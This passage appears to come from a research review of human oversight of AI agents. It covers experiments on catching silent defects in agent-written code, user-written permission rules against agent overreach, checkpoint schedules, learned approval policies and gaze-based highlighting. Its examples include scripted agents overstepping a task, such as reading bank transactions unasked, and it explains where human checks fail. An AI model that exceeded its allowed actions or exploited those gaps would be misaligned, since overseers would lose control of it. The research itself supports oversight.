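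| Where the 43 failed cases broke down | Cases |
|---|---|
| The participant relied on the supplied checks alone | 6 |
| Further checks were general, such as asking the agent to check its code | 23 |
| The participant tested a real requirement, but not the faulty one | 5 |
| A test exposed the defect, but the participant did not recognise it | 5 |
| The participant recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

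In the billing task, for example, the faulty code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not reveal this, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

The five participants who overlooked the evidence in front of them made the same kind of error as the radiologists who missed the gorilla. But in 34 of the 43 cases, participants never produced any evidence of the defect. A trigger that only detects whether someone is checking would not have fired in most of these cases.

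### Testing the possible triggers

| Measure | Defect fixed | Defect not fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence, out of 5 | 4.25 | 4.05 |
| Own rating of thoroughness, out of 5 | 4.14 | 3.49 |
| Time on task | 10.8 minutes | 5.8 minutes |
| Share of time without typing | 62% | 43% |
| Fixations (moments when the eye rests on one spot) per minute | 147 | 167 |
| Heart and breathing measures | No reliable difference | No reliable difference |

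Low confidence is a poor trigger for requesting another look. A system that made this request whenever confidence was 3 or lower would have responded to only 9 of the 43 failures.

Gaze looks more useful in the table, but the pattern did not hold within individuals. Sixteen participants corrected one silent defect and missed the other, and they made about 7 more eye fixations a minute in the task they got right. A trigger set from the group averages would have tended to warn them during that task instead of the one where they missed the defect. These measures summarize eye movements without showing which lines a participant read, so they do not rule out a trigger based on where participants look.

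The heart and breathing measures came from a watch and covered whole tasks, so they could have missed brief changes. They showed participants becoming calmer over the session, but this doesn't help in deciding when to warn someone.

Time on task best distinguished participants who found the defect from those who missed it. But finding the defect may itself have added the extra time, since those participants then had to correct the code and test it again. If every participant checked for 5.8 minutes and those who found the defect took another 5 minutes to fix it, the averages would match those in the table, but time would not distinguish the two groups while a warning could still help.

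Differences between tasks are another reason not to use a simple time limit. The billing task had the shortest average time, at 6.1 minutes, and the highest success rate, at 75%. A task on merging overlapping class times took 8.7 minutes on average, and only one participant in 12 fixed the defect. A rule to question anyone who finished quickly would probably have caused the most interruptions on the task people did best.

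Pauses in typing have the same weakness. People stop typing to read or think, but also while they wait for the agent to repair a defect they found. One person in Dissanayake and colleagues' preliminary interviews scrolled through YouTube while an agent worked, and a keyboard log would record that as a pause too. Participants rated their thoroughness after each task, when those who had just fixed a defect had good reason to feel thorough.

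To test whether time spent can serve as a warning, researchers would have to measure it only until a participant first suspects a defect. They could then check whether participants who missed the defect had moved on sooner. The synchronised recordings should allow at least a rough version of this analysis.

The breakdown of failed cases suggests a trigger based on what the tests have covered. A system could compare the tests with the task's requirements and flag that no test has included a refund. Dissanayake and colleagues propose highlighting untested requirements but have not tried it. The system would need an accurate list of requirements, and an agent that misread a requirement while writing the code might also leave it off the list.

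### How long a visible failure keeps people alert

Failures could also act as a trigger if people relax after a run of successes. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, compared with 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The difference was significant (p = 0.046) and remained so after adjusting for task difficulty.

However, the 11 cases came from only six people. If participants had fixed two of them instead of one, a simple comparison of the two counts would no longer be significant. A count of 1 in 11 is compatible with a true rate from below 1% to 41%, and 12 in 24 with a rate from 29% to 71%. These ranges understate the uncertainty because most participants contributed two cases. The counts are also slightly uncertain, since they add up to 13 of 35, or 37%, while the paper reports a combined rate of 40%.

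Participants fixed 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in the same round of three tasks. If a failure briefly raised alertness, the rate should rise above 39% and then return to about that level. The rate directly after a failure was 50%, but that increase could be due to chance, and the subsequent drop to 9% is much larger than a return to 39%. The comparison is also less clear because half of the "before" cases come from the second round, after every participant had encountered a visible failure in the first.

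The experiment therefore justifies a larger test, but not a rule that calls for extra checks whenever the last task went well. Researchers would need about 93 independent cases in each group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a rate of 50% from one of 30%. The rule would also be hard to use with a good agent, because if one task in 20 visibly fails, it would apply to 95% of tasks.

Participants fixed 10 of 36 defects in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. They were no more likely to do extra checks in the second round, but they recognised more of the defects. Between rounds, they had seen which of their first three solutions were wrong, and one said this had made them look for traps. Feedback on errors that people missed may be more useful than experiencing an obvious failure. However, practice could also explain the improvement, because every group received feedback.

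### Three ways of giving permission

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested how people approve actions beforehand, whereas the coding experiment tested how they review finished work. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of email and travel. Eleven of the agent's 18 actions were necessary for what the user had asked. The other seven were overreach, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget.

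One group approved or refused every action. In another group, an AI reviewer approved eight necessary actions and referred the other ten, including all those that overreached, to the participant. People in the last group set their own rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

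| | Approve everything | AI reviewer | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Share of overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Share of overreach requests approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach. They blocked significantly less than people asked to approve every action, but the difference from the AI reviewer is not statistically significant after Yan corrects for multiple comparisons. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and they then approved two-thirds of the overreach those rules sent back to them. For private information, 23 of 35 people chose "ask", although "never" would have blocked two overreaching actions and nothing useful.

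The experiment does not show why they approved so much. Haste is an unlikely reason, since they spent about 9 seconds on each request, compared with 8 in the group that approved everything. Perhaps the written rules made them feel protected. Yan found no reliable difference between the groups in how much control people felt they had.

The group with the AI reviewer had more time per request (12 seconds) and fewer harmless requests to get through, but blocked no more overreach than the group that approved everything. Designers who expect people to judge better once a filter has removed the easy cases may therefore be wrong. However, the extra time may only reflect harder requests.

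These blocking rates are among the few direct estimates of *d*, the probability that an operator stops a wrong action. The rate was about 0.6 for people who had to approve every action, which is between the 0.3 and 0.9 in the earlier examples. It may not carry over to real work, where overreach should be much rarer than seven actions in 18 and mistakes have consequences. Some approvals were also reasonable, such as when 30 of 34 people in the first group let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome unasked.

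Yan recruited some people directly into the rules group after random assignment had ended. The result was similar without them, although only 16 people then remained in that group. The three schemes also differed in several ways at once, and researchers can isolate the effect of one feature only by holding the others constant. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes a design that does this, in which two of four approval screens give the same facts and differ only in how they organise them.

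### Checkpoints inside a long task

For long tasks with reversible steps, the designer can choose how often the operator checks. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) treat this as a scheduling problem. In their model, a user who finds an error looks through the steps since the last check to find where it began, tells the agent how to correct it and waits while the agent repeats the work from there. The model is solved backwards from the last step to find the schedule with the lowest expected total time for checking and for locating and repairing errors.

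Suppose an image-editing task has 12 steps. The user takes 10 seconds to confirm a result and 3 seconds to inspect one step, and the agent takes 10 seconds to repeat a step. Checking after steps 4, 8 and 12 instead of only at the end adds two checks, or 20 seconds.

| First error | Repair time, one check | Repair time, three checks | Net saving from three checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 3 | 109 s | 29 s | 60 s |
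| Step 11 | 53 s | 29 s | 4 s |
| None | 0 s | 0 s | −20 s |

The benefit comes mainly from early errors, because the agent would otherwise build many more steps on them.

Zhou and colleagues tested their checkpoint schedule with 48 people, who supervised a simulated agent in shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Tasks took an average of 229 seconds with the checkpoints and 265 seconds with a single check at the end, a reduction of 13.5%. Most of the gain came from early errors, for which the checkpoints saved about 29% of the time, but they made people 4.5% slower when errors came late. Most participants (81%) preferred the checkpoints.

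Six of every seven trials contained an error, so the average saving would be smaller with a more reliable agent. Zhou and colleagues varied the agent's reliability in a simulation of a 16-step task. The best schedule for an agent that performed 99% of steps correctly included only the final check.

The participants compared the model's schedule only with checking at the end, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of well-chosen moments from the benefit of having any earlier checks. Only a simulation compared the schedule with checks at random steps. The model's schedule did slightly better than the best random policy, which had the same number of checks. The number of checks therefore seems to matter more than their exact position when all steps are about equally reliable.

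The model also assumes that a check always reveals any existing error. In the preliminary study with eight people, participants missed an existing error in 5 of 40 trials. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study missed far more, although the defects in that study were harder to see. A missed error would also make the model wrong about earlier steps, because it treats every step before a seemingly successful check as correct and searches only later steps for problems.

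### Learning when to ask from past approvals

Unlike a fixed schedule, the coding agent described in *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and colleagues, 2026) learns what a particular user wants to see from that user's decisions. Its policy scores each proposed action on 13 features, such as the size of the change, its security sensitivity, and earlier approvals, refusals and test failures. Depending on the score, the agent proceeds silently, proceeds and lists the action for later inspection, or stops to ask. Users can also set absolute limits, such as a folder the agent may never change.

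Shukla and colleagues surveyed 21 software engineers before building Hedwig, and 11 wanted the agent to check in at key milestones. However, no people took part in the evaluation of the learned policy. The researchers trained the policy on the decisions of two invented developers, one cautious and one permissive, and had an AI model judge which of 11 changes required a question.

For the cautious developer, Hedwig asked about all four changes that the judge considered necessary and two others. Claude Code, which was given the same preferences as written instructions, asked about only two of the four. For the permissive developer, Hedwig asked four unnecessary questions and Claude Code asked none. The test shows that the policy can respond to different histories, but with so few changes, it gives little evidence of how often the policy would ask a real developer the right question.

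More fundamentally, approvals are a poor measure of safety. In the evaluation, a developer who approved at least 90% of requests was treated as preferring fewer questions. Claude Code's users accept 93% of requests, so they would meet this threshold on average, but such a rate hardly depends on how many errors they catch. A developer who became careless would approve slightly more requests and so be asked less often. Salerno and colleagues' warning about treating repeated approval as a preference therefore applies to Hedwig.

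Hedwig's use of test failures is only a partial safeguard because silent defects pass the tests. A learned policy would be safer if it also used errors people discovered later, since these show which approvals were mistakes.

### Highlights trained on simulated gaze

Klößner, Belo and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent support for Human Oversight*, come closest to using a model of visual attention as a trigger. Their system decides which readings to highlight for someone supervising four delivery drones. Each drone has eight readings, such as battery level and whether its rotors work. The system learns through trial and error (reinforcement learning) with a simulated user.

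At each step of the simulation, the readings change and the system chooses its highlights. A gaze model then predicts where the user is likely to look next. The simulated user learns the current value of whatever reading it looks at and keeps its old belief about all the others. The system's penalty at each step is

Σ w × |actual value − believed value| + 500 × number of highlights

where w is the importance of a reading. A rotor's on-off state has a weight of 100 and the distance to the drone's target has a weight of 1. If the user wrongly believes that a rotor is working, the penalty is 100 per step. Showing a highlight for one step adds 500, so it pays only if it spares the user more than five steps of being wrong.

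In an earlier study, members of the team had tuned the gaze model on data from people monitoring drones, so it has some basis in human behaviour. They have not tested the highlighting policy on people. They assessed it qualitatively in the simulation, where it often highlighted critical situations such as a failed rotor but sometimes missed cases where a highlight would probably have helped.

The policy depends heavily on the gaze model and on the researchers' choice of 500 for the penalty. Like other gaze triggers, it treats a look as a successful check, so a real supervisor who looked at a failed rotor without noticing the failure would get no further highlight.

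### Which attention-model inputs agent work can provide

The drone display suits an attention model because every reading has a fixed place, a value available to the computer and an importance a designer can set. An agent's text and code only partly meet these conditions.

| Input | Drone display | Agent's text and code |
|---|---|---|
| Event rate | How often a reading changes | The system can count actions and edits, but not errors that nobody has found |
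| Value | Importance of each reading | The type of action often indicates the possible harm, but the size of an edit does not |
| Location | A fixed place for each reading | Files and lines have places, but a defect may lie in a mismatch between two texts |

Event rate has only a partial counterpart in supervising AI agents. A busy agent makes many edits, but the number of edits does not indicate the number of errors, and a silent defect produces no noticeable event. Zhou and colleagues instead use the probability that each step is correct. They propose estimating it from test results on similar tasks and updating the estimate as the agent succeeds or fails, which works only if someone finds the failures.

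Senders's sampling rates concern how often to read a dial, which has to be read again because it keeps moving. The rates could also apply to agents that are still running. Finished code stays the same until someone edits it, so the operator has to decide what to read and how thoroughly, rather than how often to look.

Value has the closest counterpart, at least for actions. Paying, sending and deleting have consequences that most users recognise, and a computer can sort many tools into such categories. Yan tested an AI classifier on 120 tools that three people had labelled. When a rule banned a certain kind of action outright, the classifier let through 14% of the tools it should have stopped. It classified each tool by what it could do in general, not by the details of each use, so it could not distinguish a routine payment from one to a stranger.

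The importance of a line of code is harder to judge. In the task with overlapping class times, the agent wrote "less than or equal to" where it needed "less than", so its program merged classes that ran back to back. Only one participant in 12 fixed this defect. A system that judged importance by the amount of changed code would have ranked it very low, because the error was a single character.

Location carries over least well from the drone display to code. The drone system has the location where a rotor failure will appear, so it can check whether the supervisor has looked there. To do the same with code, a system would need to identify the defective line, and then it could report the defect itself. A less ambitious system could check whether someone has opened a file that handles payments, since it can identify such files in advance. But a participant who reads the right line may still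 miss the defect if they don't compare the line with the task's requirements.

An interface can give code a more stable layout. *Vibe-GUIDE* (Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026) draws a map of a program's main functions and highlights the parts that the agent has changed. An attention model can use the locations on this map, though each covers far more than a single dial. In a randomised experiment, eight developers used the map and eight used only a chat window. The two groups understood the program about equally well overall. The developers with the map better understood how its parts related, but reported higher mental demand and less trust in the agent. The study did not measure whether the map helped people catch the agent's errors.
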